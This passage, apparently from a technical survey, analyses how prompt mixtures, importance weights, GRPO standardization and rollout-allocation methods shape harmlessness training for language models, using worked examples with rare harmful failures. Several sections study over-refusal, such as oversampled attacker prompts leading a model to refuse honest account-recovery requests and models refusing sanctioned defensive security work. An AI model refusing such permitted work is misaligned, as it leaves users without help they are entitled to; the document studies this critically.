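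*CurveRL* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, also argues that the best prompt weights depend on the utility a developer assigns to the model's success rates on different prompts. For example, a developer who values the first few successes on a hard problem will choose different weights from one who values near-perfect reliability. If the utility values each prompt separately, a prompt's best weight depends only on its own success rate.

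### An argument that the mixture does not matter

The multiplier $q(x)/d(x)$ looks important, but there is a sound argument that it has no effect on the final model. It has five premises:

1. The objective includes a KL penalty with a positive coefficient $\beta$, which holds the policy near a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.
2. The model can change its responses to one prompt without changing its responses to any other.
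3. Training continues until the objective reaches its maximum.
4. The training distribution gives some probability to every prompt that users send.
5. Each response to a given text earns the same average reward in training as it would in deployment.

Under these premises, the developer maximizes

$$\sum_x q(x)\left[\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right].$$

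Each bracket involves only the responses to its own prompt, so one can maximize the brackets separately, a step that *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) also uses. Multiplying a bracket by a positive number does not move its maximum. The best policy is therefore

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, give this formula as standard background. *EXACT* (2026), which concerns personalized responses, includes a short proof that the maximum is unique for any positive $\beta$, because the KL penalty makes each bracket strictly concave. The training distribution does not appear in the formula.

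Suppose the reference model is harmful 1% of the time on a class B prompt, safe answers get a reward of 1, harmful ones get 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The best policy is then harmful about 0.14% of the time, whether class B makes up 0.1% of training prompts or 50%. If the developer doubles the reward for safe answers, the figure falls to about 0.02%. Reflecting severity in the reward changes the best policy because it increases the reward relative to the KL penalty. Oversampling multiplies both by the same factor, so it leaves the best policy unchanged.

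Each premise fails to some extent in real training.

Many recipes for reasoning models omit the KL penalty. Without it, every policy that always earns the top reward is equally good, and the course of training determines which one the model reaches. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that the policy in its theoretical model then collapses onto the successful strategies that were most probable at the start. A harmlessness run could likewise settle on a stock refusal when a safe, useful reply would earn the same reward. Even with a penalty, the formula is an idealization, because practical algorithms optimize substitutes that only approximate the KL-penalized objective (*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, 2026).

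A language model answers every prompt with the same parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. An update that makes the model refuse a request for malware may therefore also make it refuse some harmless programming requests. When this happens, the training distribution affects the balance between complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. In Angell and colleagues' unsafe copies, a single change to the model weakened refusal across many different requests, which is evidence that refusals of different requests depend on shared parameters.

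*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an extreme example of shared parameters in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reinforcement learning stage. The policy in the example had one parameter to set the probabilities of three responses, whose rewards were 1, 2 and 0. Equal probabilities would give an average reward of 1. With ten comparisons of each pair of responses, training made the best response the most probable and raised the average to 1.17. With 50 comparisons of one pair and five of each of the other two, the best response became the least probable and the average fell to about 0.9. A large language model is far more flexible, so conflicts between comparisons should usually be milder.

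**Training to the maximum.** Real runs stop early, and the mixture determines how far the policy has moved by then. Suppose one parameter controls the log-odds of a harmful response to class B prompts, with a reward of 1 for a safe answer and 0 for a harmful one. If the policy follows the expected unweighted gradient and there is no KL penalty, the probability $p$ of harm changes as

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-q\,p^2(1-p)^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{1}{p(t)}\approx\frac{1}{p(0)}+qt\quad\text{for small }p,$$

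where $q$ is class B's share of the draws and $t$ is the total step size so far. Cutting $p$ from 1% to 0.1% takes 1,800 units of $t$ at a share of 50% and 900,000 at a share of 0.1%. The next tenfold cut takes ten times as long again. With importance weights, $d$ replaces $q$ in the equation, and the average pace is as slow as on ordinary traffic. A developer with a limited budget can therefore have a good reason to omit the weights even if the final policy would be the same in the end.

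A training set contains very few of the exact prompts users will send, so the model's behavior on the rest depends on how it generalizes from its training prompts. Sun and colleagues tested this for general answer quality. They built two preference datasets from the answers of one 8-billion-parameter model, one using prompts from a large collection of real chatbot conversations and the other using synthetic prompts. The same reward model scored the answers in both. On held-out prompts from the real conversations, the model trained on real prompts received higher rewards across three runs. The experiment shows that the choice of prompts can matter when the starting model and reward model stay the same, though it did not cover safety.

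### When the same words come from different users

The fifth premise fails when a prompt does not reveal what its sender wants. More parameters, longer training and better coverage do not help, because the model receives the same text whatever the sender wants.

Suppose the text asks for help getting into an online account without the password. Most people who send it have locked themselves out, but a few want to break into someone else's account. The model can comply or refuse. The penalty is 10 for complying with a harmful user, 1 for refusing an honest one, and 0 for the correct choice. Harmful users send half of the prompts with this text in training, but only 1% in deployment.

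| | Harmful users | Average cost of complying | Average cost of refusing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 50% | 5.0 | 0.5 | Refuse |
| Deployment | 1% | 0.1 | 0.99 | Comply |

Complying is better whenever fewer than one in eleven users are harmful. A model that learns the best choice for training will refuse everyone in deployment, incurring nearly ten times the penalty of complying with everyone. In effect, the training mixture makes wrong compliance count more heavily than the reward specifies. It makes the ratio of harmful to honest users 99 times higher than in deployment, which has the same effect on this choice as raising the penalty for wrong compliance from 10 to 990.

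A KL penalty makes the best policy comply with some probability instead of always or never. That probability still depends on the average reward over everyone who sends the text, which depends on the mixture. With $\beta=1$ and a reference model that complies half the time, the best policy complies about 1% of the time under the training mixture and 71% under the deployment mixture.

The change in who sends the text causes the error. Even if the developer drew this text a thousand times as often as it occurs in use, refusing would still be the wrong choice as long as 1% of its senders were harmful. But the mix of senders could easily change by accident. Human red-teamers write prompts with harmful aims, and a developer who labels prompts by how they were collected would mark an ambiguous request from a red-teamer as harmful. The same words from an ordinary user might never enter the training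 set.

A grader that sees only the text needs a rule for unclear cases. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) includes a prompt for rating a user's intent as definitely benign, unclear or definitely malicious, with account recovery as one example of an unclear request. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) lists properties that can decide whether to refuse a request, including how often legitimate users would be expected to make it. A grading rule with this criterion includes an estimate of use in deployment, which the training mixture can't change.

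A wrong assumption about intent can lead a model to refuse legitimate security work. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), models refused 12.2% of requests even though every request came from a sanctioned defensive competition. A training mixture with too many prompts from attackers would produce this kind of error, though other causes could too.

A partial answer can limit the damage. Suppose a reply explains the official recovery process but leaves out methods for getting around it, and has a loss of 0.2 with an honest user and 0.5 with a harmful one. Its average loss under the training mixture is 0.35, lower than for either refusing or complying. In deployment its loss is about 0.2. The mixture still leads to the wrong choice, since full compliance would have half that loss, but refusing would have five times as much.

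### Earlier work on rare events and altered training conditions

Researchers in robotics and control faced similar problems before language models became common. They often train their systems in a simulator, where they can make storms, equipment failures or icy roads as frequent as they like.

Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, considered rare events that happen regardless of what the agent does. If the true probability of an event is $\epsilon$ and the simulator uses $\hat\epsilon$, their method multiplies the learning target after an event by $\epsilon/\hat\epsilon$ and after a normal step by $(1-\epsilon)/(1-\hat\epsilon)$. It also adjusts $\hat\epsilon$ during learning to match the share of total value that comes from rare events. This adjustment suits events that reliably have large consequences, so it would suit class B less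 well, because 99 out of 100 responses to those prompts are harmless.

One test of the method used a simulated telecommunications network linking ten North American cities, where each link failed about once in 1,460 days. The method settled on a rate of about one failure per link every 54 days. Its estimate of the network's value converged quickly, while ordinary learning reached the same value much more slowly. The weights had therefore preserved the objective, as the theory predicts. But the method only estimated how well a fixed policy would do, without improving the policy.

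Ciosek and Whiteson (2017), in *OFFER*, extended the idea to learning the policy itself. Their method, off-environment reinforcement learning, alternates between improving the policy with an importance-weighted gradient and adjusting the proposal distribution to reduce that gradient's variance. They proved that the policy converges to a local optimum under stated conditions, including that the proposal gives every outcome some probability. A poor proposal slows learning but does not change the objective.

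One test modified a standard task in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. In 1% of episodes, the landscape shifted and all penalties became 1,000 times larger. These episodes dominated the true objective, and the penalties directly reflected their severity. A policy trained with ordinary policy gradients learned to handle normal episodes but made almost no progress on the overall objective. With the learned proposal, about 80% of training episodes contained the rare event, and the policy learned to deal with it, though it learned more slowly on normal episodes.

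In a second version, the car could not detect the rare event, so one policy had to serve both landscapes. The method then sampled the event about 90% of the time. Importance weights corrected for this oversampling, so the policy still balanced the two landscapes according to the event's true probability of 1%. The account-recovery example has no such correction. The policy also soon caught up on normal episodes, because the two landscapes were similar enough that learning on one helped with the other.

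The large penalties caused another problem, which would also affect language models. Some parameters mattered only in rare episodes, where gradients were far larger, so no single learning rate suited every parameter. Ciosek and Whiteson scaled each parameter's update separately to keep the large gradients from rare events from determining the step size for all the other parameters.

*FIRE* (Siew, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) applies weighted oversampling to server failures in mobile computing, where a policy decides where to run a user's service and whether to keep a backup. The weights restore the true failure rate. A separate decision rule, which needs no retraining, accounts for how willing users are to risk a failure. A developer who wanted extra caution about harm could also keep it separate from the sampling.

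### Hidden conditions and the SAMPLR correction

*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) studies adaptive curricula, which keep selecting the training environments from which an agent seems likely to learn most. Assuming the curriculum covers every condition that can occur in deployment, the paper shows that shifting the training distribution changes the best action only if the shift affects something the agent can't determine from what it has observed. Its motivating example is black ice, which a driver can't see. If a curriculum makes ice common, a self-driving car may learn to drive slowly in good weather. If the ice were visible, the car could learn to slow down only where it appears. In the account-recovery example, the user's intent is hidden in the same way.

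The simplest correction, called naive grounding, is to draw the hidden condition at its true rate and let the curriculum choose everything else. In one test, an agent passes through up to eight locked rooms and then eats an apple or a banana, without being told which is correct. The apple is correct in 70% of games, but a correct banana earns 10 points and a correct apple only 3, so always choosing the banana is best, averaging 3.0 points against 2.1 for always choosing the apple. Agents trained on random games averaged only about 1.0, because they struggled with the longer games. Agents trained on an unrestricted curriculum did even worse, because it kept switching which fruit was usually correct. Keeping the apple correct in 70% of games while the curriculum varied the rooms gave the best results.

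Naive grounding gives up control over the hidden condition, so an agent trained this way sees little ice. Jiang and colleagues therefore proposed Sample-Matched Prioritized Level Replay (SAMPLR), which lets the curriculum pick icy tracks but corrects each training step:

1. Use the agent's observations so far to infer how probable each ice condition would be under the true distribution.
2. Put a second simulator in the same physical state as the first and redraw the hidden ice from those probabilities.
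3. Apply the agent's chosen action in the second simulator.
4. Train on the reward and next state that result there.

The agent visits the situations that icy roads produce but learns from outcomes that occur as often as in reality. The table gives average returns on simulated Formula 1 tracks over ten training runs. Under the true distribution, about 6% of track sections were icy on average.

| Ice on the test tracks | Random tracks | Uncorrected curriculum | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
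|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR matched naive grounding under normal conditions and did clearly better at ice rates of 40% and 60%. The uncorrected curriculum came last in every row. Its selection rule was intended to find difficult cases, but it gave the agent less ice than random selection did, probably because tracks without ice allow higher returns and so scored higher under the rule.

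Applying the correction to a chat model is simple when the conversation is one message and one reply. Hidden intent then affects only the final reward, so SAMPLR reduces to naive grounding. The developer could sample the account-recovery request as often as desired and label 1% of its senders as harmful. Giving every compliant answer a penalty of 0.1 and every refusal a penalty of 0.99 would produce the same expected gradient with less noise. Longer conversations are harder because the user's next message depends on their intent. The developer would need a simulated user whose intent could be redrawn partway through in a way that fits the conversation so far.

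Either way, the developer needs to know the true share of harmful senders. Jiang and colleagues assume that the true distribution is known or can be estimated from samples. Samples are of limited use for estimating user intent, because conversation logs seldom record why someone asked.

An adaptive curriculum may also affect how well the model continues to learn. *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula* (Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues, 2026) compared adaptive and random selection on simulated physics tasks over two billion steps. The network trained with the adaptive curriculum earned higher returns, but its internal representations became less varied and its predictions ranked outcomes less accurately. Limiting the size of the parameters and changing how the network predicted values improved performance without changing the curriculum rule. The comparison does not show that the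 curriculum caused the deterioration, and the networks were not language models.

### Do importance weights still work in large networks?

Importance weights make the expected gradient correct, but they may have little effect on the final network. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained image classifiers to separate cats from dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, most of the networks classified about the same share of test images as dogs regardless of the weights. Networks trained with different importance weights agreed on individual images about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting points.

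The effect also faded when BERT, an early language model, was trained to recognize paraphrases, but only after more than 100 passes through the training data. People usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes. An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored some of the effect, as did batch normalization, which rescales activations inside the network. Dropout, which randomly disables units during training, did not.

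The theory behind this result starts with data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly. On such data, gradient descent with a standard loss such as cross-entropy eventually approaches the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. That boundary depends on where the nearest examples lie, not on their weights in the loss. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, showed that weights still affect how fast training approaches this boundary, and that they continue to affect the solution when a linear model cannot separate the examples.

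Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the negative result to a broad class of methods that change the weights during training. ERM, or empirical risk minimization, is ordinary unweighted training. Their result assumes that the model has more parameters than training examples and is trained to convergence, as *Contextures* (2025) explains when restating it.

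Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, disputed the idea that importance weights lose their effect because networks are large. They traced the problem to losses that shrink exponentially as the model becomes more confident. Under such a loss, the examples closest to the decision boundary eventually dominate training, whatever their importance weights. With a loss that shrinks more slowly, as a power of the confidence, the weights kept their effect even when the model fitted every training example. In image experiments, this raised test accuracy by as much as nine percentage points over weighted cross-entropy.

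Wang and colleagues also note that giving an example a weight of ten is the same as including it ten times. The effect of repeating a few risky prompts may therefore fade too, but adding new ones can move the boundary. Similarly, when Byrd and Lipton removed examples from one class, the network's predictions clearly changed, and reweighting the loss did not undo the change. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), also found that the effect of the weights faded, and that an L2 penalty restored it only when the training classes were balanced.

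It is uncertain how far this applies to harmlessness training. Reinforcement learning uses fresh rollouts, and runs are often short. Kim and colleagues went through their prompts three times, far fewer passes than it took for the weights' effect to fade in BERT. Hidden intent should also preserve the effect, because a model can't separate identical texts that have conflicting labels. This no longer holds if small differences in wording let the model memorize each prompt's label. Similarly, when Byrd and Lipton gave 5% of the images the wrong label, the network still fitted the training set and the weights still had little effect.

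Their experiments recorded which class each network preferred but not how small the probability of the other class had become, which matters when harm is rare. In the one-parameter model above, counting an example 999 times as much shifts the log-odds by about 6.9 after enough training. As the log-odds grow, that shift has less and less effect on which answer is more probable, but the probability of the harmful answer remains about 999 times lower than it would be without the extra weight, so two models can make the same choice on nearly every prompt and still have very different harm rates in deployment.

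Importance weights have improved language models in other parts of training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) used them to keep a reward model accurate as the policy's answers changed, and the policy reached a higher final reward without additional data. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) weighted sample answers by their probability under the model being trained and also reported strong results. Both methods correct for differences in responses, not for how often each prompt occurs.

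## Dividing a fixed number of rollouts among prompts

After choosing the prompts for a training step, a developer must decide how many rollouts to give each one. Many recipes use the same number for every prompt, often eight. Dividing the same total unevenly can make the update less noisy, and in 2026 several teams published methods for finding a better split. They tested these methods mostly on mathematics problems, where prompts on which the model rarely fails matter much less than they do in harmlessness training.

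### The allocation rule

Suppose prompt $x$ has weight $w(x)$ in the training objective and gets $n(x)$ of the $N$ rollouts in a step. Let $\sigma(x)$ be the standard deviation of the gradient from one rollout on $x$. Averaging $n(x)$ independent rollouts divides the variance by $n(x)$, so the variance of the whole update is the first factor on the right-hand side of

$$\Big(\sum_x w(x)\,\sigma(x)\Big)^2\le\Big(\sum_x\frac{w(x)^2\sigma(x)^2}{n(x)}\Big)\Big(\sum_x n(x)\Big).$$

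This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality again. The last factor is fixed at $N$, so the variance is lowest when the two sides are equal. That happens when each prompt's number of rollouts $n(x)$ is proportional to its weight $w(x)$ times the standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ of its gradient. *How to Allocate, How to Learn?* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives this rule for prompts of equal weight.

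The rule leaves the objective unchanged only if the training code averages over each prompt's rollouts before averaging across prompts. If it averages over all rollouts at once, a prompt with four times as many rollouts gets four times the weight, which amounts to oversampling it.

Measuring $\sigma(x)$ directly is expensive in a large model, so researchers use the variance of the reward instead. A pass-or-fail reward has variance $p(1-p)$, where $p$ can be the probability of either outcome. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, show when this substitution works. They replace each rollout's log-probability gradient by its length and assume that this length is uncorrelated with the reward. With rewards of 1 and −1 and a baseline averaged over the other rollouts, the variance of a prompt's contribution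 is then

$$\frac{4\,\sigma_Z^2\,p(1-p)}{n-1},$$

where $\sigma_Z^2$ is the variance of the gradient's length. If $\sigma_Z^2$ is the same for every prompt, only $p(1-p)$ distinguishes one prompt from another. Nguyen and colleagues support both assumptions with statistical tests, but the first is less plausible for harmlessness, because refusals are often short and formulaic while harmful answers are longer and more varied.

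The rule uses the standard deviation, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which falls slowly as failures become rarer. With equal weights, a class B prompt from the running example, where the model fails 1% of the time, should get about a fifth as many rollouts as a prompt where it fails half the time. With deployment shares as the weights, class B as a whole gets 9% of the rollouts, the same share as under the best prompt proposal for estimating the harm rate.

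Fang and colleagues' algorithm departs from their own rule by allocating rollouts in proportion to an estimate of $p(1-p)$ itself, within upper and lower limits. Without those limits, the class B prompt would get a twenty-fifth of the rollouts instead of a fifth.

### Groups that give no signal

In GRPO, a group whose rollouts all score alike has no reward gradient. A group of eight is useful only if it is mixed, with at least one pass and one failure. The chance of this is

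$$1-p^8-(1-p)^8.$$

| Failure probability, $p$ | Chance that a group of eight is mixed | Average rollouts per mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 8 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 14 |
| 0.01 (class B) | 7.7% | 104 |
| 0.0001 | 0.08% | 10,000 |
| 0.000001 (class A) | 0.0008% | 1 million |

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give this formula for safety training in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*. They report that about half of the groups on harmful prompts gave no signal because all eight responses were unsafe. The rest of the training objective, which included a bonus for varied responses, still acted on the model. On difficult prompts, unsafe answers remained common and became more diverse.

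To restore the missing signal, the full method also trained on safe reference answers. On the HarmBench test, Qwen3-4B gave harmful responses to 38.2% of prompts before training, 32.6% after plain GRPO and 3.2% after the full method. The full method included several other changes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of restoring the signal.

Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, found groups of both kinds. Before GRPO, their model refused nearly all plain harmful requests and complied with nearly all of the adversarial rewrites they had selected. GRPO still raised its refusal rate on those rewrites from 0% to 48%, so even a small share of mixed groups can change a model considerably.

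At a failure rate of 1%, it would be premature to treat the all-safe groups as a sign that training has saturated, which is how Chen and colleagues interpret them. The 480 or so harmful responses in a run of 48,000 class B rollouts fall into about 464 of the 6,000 groups, so nearly every harmful response has safe ones to compare it with. The other 5,500 or so groups give no signal because they contain no failures, and regrouping the same responses would recover very little signal.

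DAPO generates complete groups, discards those that are not mixed, and continues until the batch is full. For class B, it would have to generate about 13 groups for each one it kept. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports that when DAPO was used to train a safety classifier, its filter repeatedly rejected entire batches, and the resampling used up the generation limit and ended training early. Plain GRPO did not have this problem. The classifier's groups were often all failures, whereas class B's are usually all passes, but the filter discards both kinds.

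### What standardization does to a lone failure

GRPO's usual division by the group's standard deviation magnifies a rare failure. If one rollout in eight fails, the average reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.331. The failure gets an advantage of

$$\frac{0-0.875}{0.331}\approx-2.65,$$

and each of the seven passes gets about 0.38. In an evenly split group, the advantages are −1 and 1. Code that uses the sample standard deviation gives the lone failure about −2.47.

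Standardization is therefore another form of reweighting. It multiplies the update from the group with one failure by about 3 and the update from the evenly split group by 2. In very large groups, the multiplier approaches $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and the average update follows the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{1-p}$ instead of the success rate $1-p$. This objective gives more weight to prompts on which the model almost always succeeds or almost always fails. For class B, the multiplier would approach 10, but groups of eight limit it to about 3.

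A lone failure among $G$ rollouts gets an advantage of $-\sqrt{G-1}$, which is −1 in a group of two and about −7.9 in a group of 64. Group size therefore affects how strongly training penalizes rare failures compared with common ones, even if the prompts and rewards stay the same.

Dividing by a small standard deviation also magnifies small differences in a graded reward. Markasserithodi and colleagues score refusals from 0.55 to 1 according to quality, so eight refusals can still receive different rewards. The resulting update trains the style of refusal and doesn't teach the model to avoid complying. Kim and colleagues avoid most such differences by giving every sufficiently safe answer the full reward. When they trained on harmful prompts alone, the reward quickly saturated.

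### Four ways to find useful prompts

The recent allocation methods try to find prompts with varied rewards without generating a complete group of rollouts for every prompt. Most tests of these methods use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer.

Nguyen and colleagues' method, VIP, predicts each prompt's success rate before generating any rollouts for the step. It represents prompts as vectors and uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that uses results on one prompt to improve predictions for similar prompts. An optimizer then divides the rollouts to minimize the predicted gradient variance, giving every prompt in the batch at least three rollouts.

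They trained three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics, using an average of 8 or 16 rollouts per prompt. One of the largest improvements was on the 2024 AIME exam, where average accuracy rose from 3.4% to 9.7%. Results on individual measures were mixed, and each year's exam has only 30 problems. VIP also improved a model trained to answer questions with a search tool, and its calculations added only about 1% to training time.

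*Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes Pilot-Commit, which measures each prompt's success rate with trial rollouts. In a typical setting, it takes three times as many prompts as it needs and samples 16 rollouts on each. It skips prompts with a success rate above 75%, postpones those below 12.5%, and gives 48 more rollouts to each prompt it selects from the rest. It permanently removes any prompt that the model solves in every trial rollout.

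On mathematics problems, with models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, GRPO needed 1.5 to 1.9 times as many rollouts as Pilot-Commit to reach the target accuracy when each selected prompt got 64 or 128 rollouts. When each prompt got 16, the trial used half of them, and GRPO needed 1 to 1.4 times as many rollouts as Pilot-Commit.

Jiang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2026), in *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds*, use repeated smaller trials in a method called VIGOR:

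1. Sample two rollouts on every prompt in the batch.
2. Keep the half with the highest reward variance and sample four more on each.
3. Keep half of those and sample eight more on each.
4. Keep half again and sample 16 more on each.

An eighth of the prompts end up with 30 rollouts and half with two, for an average of eight across all prompts. VIGOR needed up to 2.3 times fewer rollouts than GRPO to reach a target accuracy in mathematics and 1.49 times fewer in programming. In an ablation, selecting by variance worked better than selecting by difficulty or at random.

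*Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026) pools information across prompts of similar difficulty. The method sorts prompts into nine bins by how many of eight attempts the untrained model gets right. For each bin, it estimates the typical reward spread and tracks how uncertain that estimate is. To choose a prompt, it draws a random value from each bin's estimated distribution and picks a prompt from the bin with the highest value. Uncertainty grows for bins it hasn't used recently, so it occasionally samples from them again.

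On mathematics, Koyluoglu's 1.7-billion-parameter model started at 37.5% accuracy. Its best accuracy after training was 41.6% with uniform sampling and 42.9% with the curriculum. On programming, the curriculum matched uniform sampling's best result with 63% of the rollouts. Sorting the mathematics prompts beforehand took 303,760 rollouts, more than nine times as many as the largest training run in the main comparison, though several runs can use the same sorting.

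Predictions can also go out of date. *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (2026) reports that predictive selection recovered most of the useful groups but became less effective as the policy changed.

### More prompts or more rollouts per prompt

These methods sample several rollouts per prompt partly because GRPO needs them to calculate its baseline. If the baseline came from elsewhere, a developer could spread the same rollouts over more prompts. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, show why this can help. With $B$ rollouts in total and $m$ on each prompt, the covariance of the update is

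$$\frac{1}{B}\Sigma_w+\frac{m}{B}\Sigma_b.$$

$\Sigma_w$ measures how much gradients vary between rollouts on the same prompt, and $\Sigma_b$ measures how much the average gradient varies between prompts. The second term grows with $m$ because the batch contains fewer different prompts. For a fixed baseline, one rollout per prompt gives the least noise. This is consistent with the allocation rule, which applies to a batch whose prompts are already chosen, so it accounts only for variation between rollouts on the same prompt.

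Choi and colleagues tested the prediction by calculating baselines from separate rollouts, and found that eight rollouts per prompt consistently produced noisier gradients than one. Their training method, POISE, uses two rollouts per prompt and predicts the baseline for each from the model's internal activations on the other. Averaged over 17 benchmarks, Qwen3-4B scored 58.1 with POISE and 56.8 with DAPO, which used eight rollouts per prompt. A simpler method, which used each rollout's reward as the baseline for the other, scored 56.4. In a separate mathematics test, POISE did worse with one rollout per prompt than with two, probably because the one-rollout baseline used less information.

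Koyluoglu found that the best batch shape depends on how prompts are selected. The table gives accuracy after 250 steps, averaged over two runs, with the learning rate tuned separately for each method and shape.

| Prompts × rollouts per prompt | Uniform sampling | Thompson-sampled curriculum | Share of signal-free groups removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 41.0% | 39.6% | 55% |
| 4 × 16 | 41.6% | 41.3% | 88% |
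| 8 × 8 | 40.2% | 42.3% | 77% |
| 32 × 4 | 40.9% | 42.9% | 57% |
| 4 × 32 | 41.6% | 42.5% | 96% |

Uniform sampling did best with few prompts and many rollouts on each, because the extra rollouts made mixed groups more common. The curriculum already selected prompts likely to produce mixed groups, so it benefited more from additional prompts. The comparison would have favored uniform sampling if it had used only the 4 × 16 shape, and the curriculum if it had used only 32 × 4.

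The learning rate could have a similar effect. For the 8 × 8 shape, the best rate for the curriculum was eight times the best rate for uniform sampling, so testing both at the same rate would have put one of them at a disadvantage.

Across the ten shapes, the share of signal-free groups removed had almost no correlation with the gain in accuracy, though ten shapes are too few to estimate this precisely. Shapes that mixed more difficulty levels within each step showed larger gains, but when Koyluoglu increased that variety directly, accuracy improved much less than the correlation predicted. The gain also depended on the training setup. Doubling the capacity of the small trained adapter reduced the gain at 8 × 8 from 2.0 points to 0.5.

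### Why rare failures look like solved problems

A math problem that the model solves 99% of the time can be skipped with little loss, but a harmlessness prompt with the same success rate is in class B, which causes most of the harm in the running example. None of the four methods reliably separates such a prompt from one that is safe in practice.

- **Pilot-Commit** would permanently remove a class B prompt after 16 safe trial rollouts, which happens 85% of the time. One failure would not save the prompt for that step either, because its success rate would still be 94%. It would need at least four failures, which happens about once in 60,000 trials.
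- **VIGOR** would see no variance in the first two rollouts 98% of the time and would rank the prompt below any that showed some.
- **VIP** would keep giving it a few rollouts whenever it appeared in a batch. But after a set of entirely safe rollouts, VIP records a preset maximum success rate, whether the true failure rate is 1% or one in a million.
- **The Thompson-sampled curriculum** would put 92% of class B prompts in the same bin as class A, and it would rarely use that bin.

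A developer could relax some of these rules. In Pilot-Commit's mathematics tests, removing the upper threshold made little difference to final accuracy. Keeping solved prompts in the pool also barely changed accuracy, but it required 30% more rollouts per step. Even in mathematics, the model failed at least once on about a fifth of the prompts that it had solved in every rollout of the previous pass.

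Other allocation rules work better when failures are rare. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) gives extra rollouts to prompts whose first rollouts all had the same result, because more rollouts might produce a different one. In the paper's illustration, one such prompt gets seven rollouts, while prompts with mixed results get two. For a class B prompt, going from two rollouts to seven raises the chance of at least one failure from 2% to 7%.

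*Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) stops sampling a prompt once a correct answer appears. A harmlessness version would have to keep sampling until a harmful answer appeared, which would take an average of 100 rollouts for class B and a million for class A.

The split between prompts and rollouts per prompt should matter less for rare failures than it does in mathematics. 48,000 class B rollouts contain about the same number of harmful responses whether they come from 48,000 prompts sampled once or 6,000 prompts sampled eight times. Choi and colleagues' second term is also small. The average gradient on a prompt shrinks roughly in proportion to $p$, so $\Sigma_b$ shrinks with $p^2$, while $\Sigma_w$ shrinks only with $p$. By this rough calculation, using eight rollouts per prompt instead of one would raise the variance for class B by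 less than 10%.

Grading errors are a more serious obstacle. Safety graders make mistakes, whereas a program can check a numerical answer almost perfectly. If a grader wrongly fails 1% of safe responses, about half of the failures it reports on class B prompts are false. Once the true failure rate falls to 0.1%, there are about ten false failures for every real one. A method that gives extra rollouts to prompts with varied rewards would then give most of them to prompts where the grader had made a mistake, and standardization would give each lone false failure an advantage of −2.65. If the errors followed a pattern, such as failing any answer that mentions a weapon, training could also increase over-refusal.

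Nguyen and colleagues leave noisy rewards to future work, and Kim, Yang and colleagues do the same for learned reward models. The four methods' developers did not test any of them on harmlessness. Chen and colleagues' experiments come closest, but their filter selects rollouts within a prompt instead of dividing them among prompts. Other studies, such as *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), test choosing prompts by their harmful rate, which is a different decision from how to divide rollouts among them.

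One of Koyluoglu's results suggests that training on prompts with frequent failures could also reduce rarer failures. The curriculum mostly used problems of medium difficulty, yet it increased the share of test problems that the model solved in all 16 attempts from 14.2% to 15.1%. The untrained model had already solved most of the newly reliable problems in 12 to 15 of 16 attempts. Sixteen attempts can show a failure rate falling from one in eight or one in 16, but they provide almost no evidence of whether it has reached one in 100,000.

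## Training on the prompts that fail most often, and the rise in refusals

A developer who has measured how often each prompt elicits harmful responses could train only on the prompts that elicit them most often. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, by three researchers at the University of Michigan, tests this idea with supervised fine-tuning on fixed safe answers, not reinforcement learning. The experiment is still informative because it compares training on these hard prompts with training on random ones, and measures how each affects the model's responses to harmless requests.

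### Choosing prompts by the model's own failures

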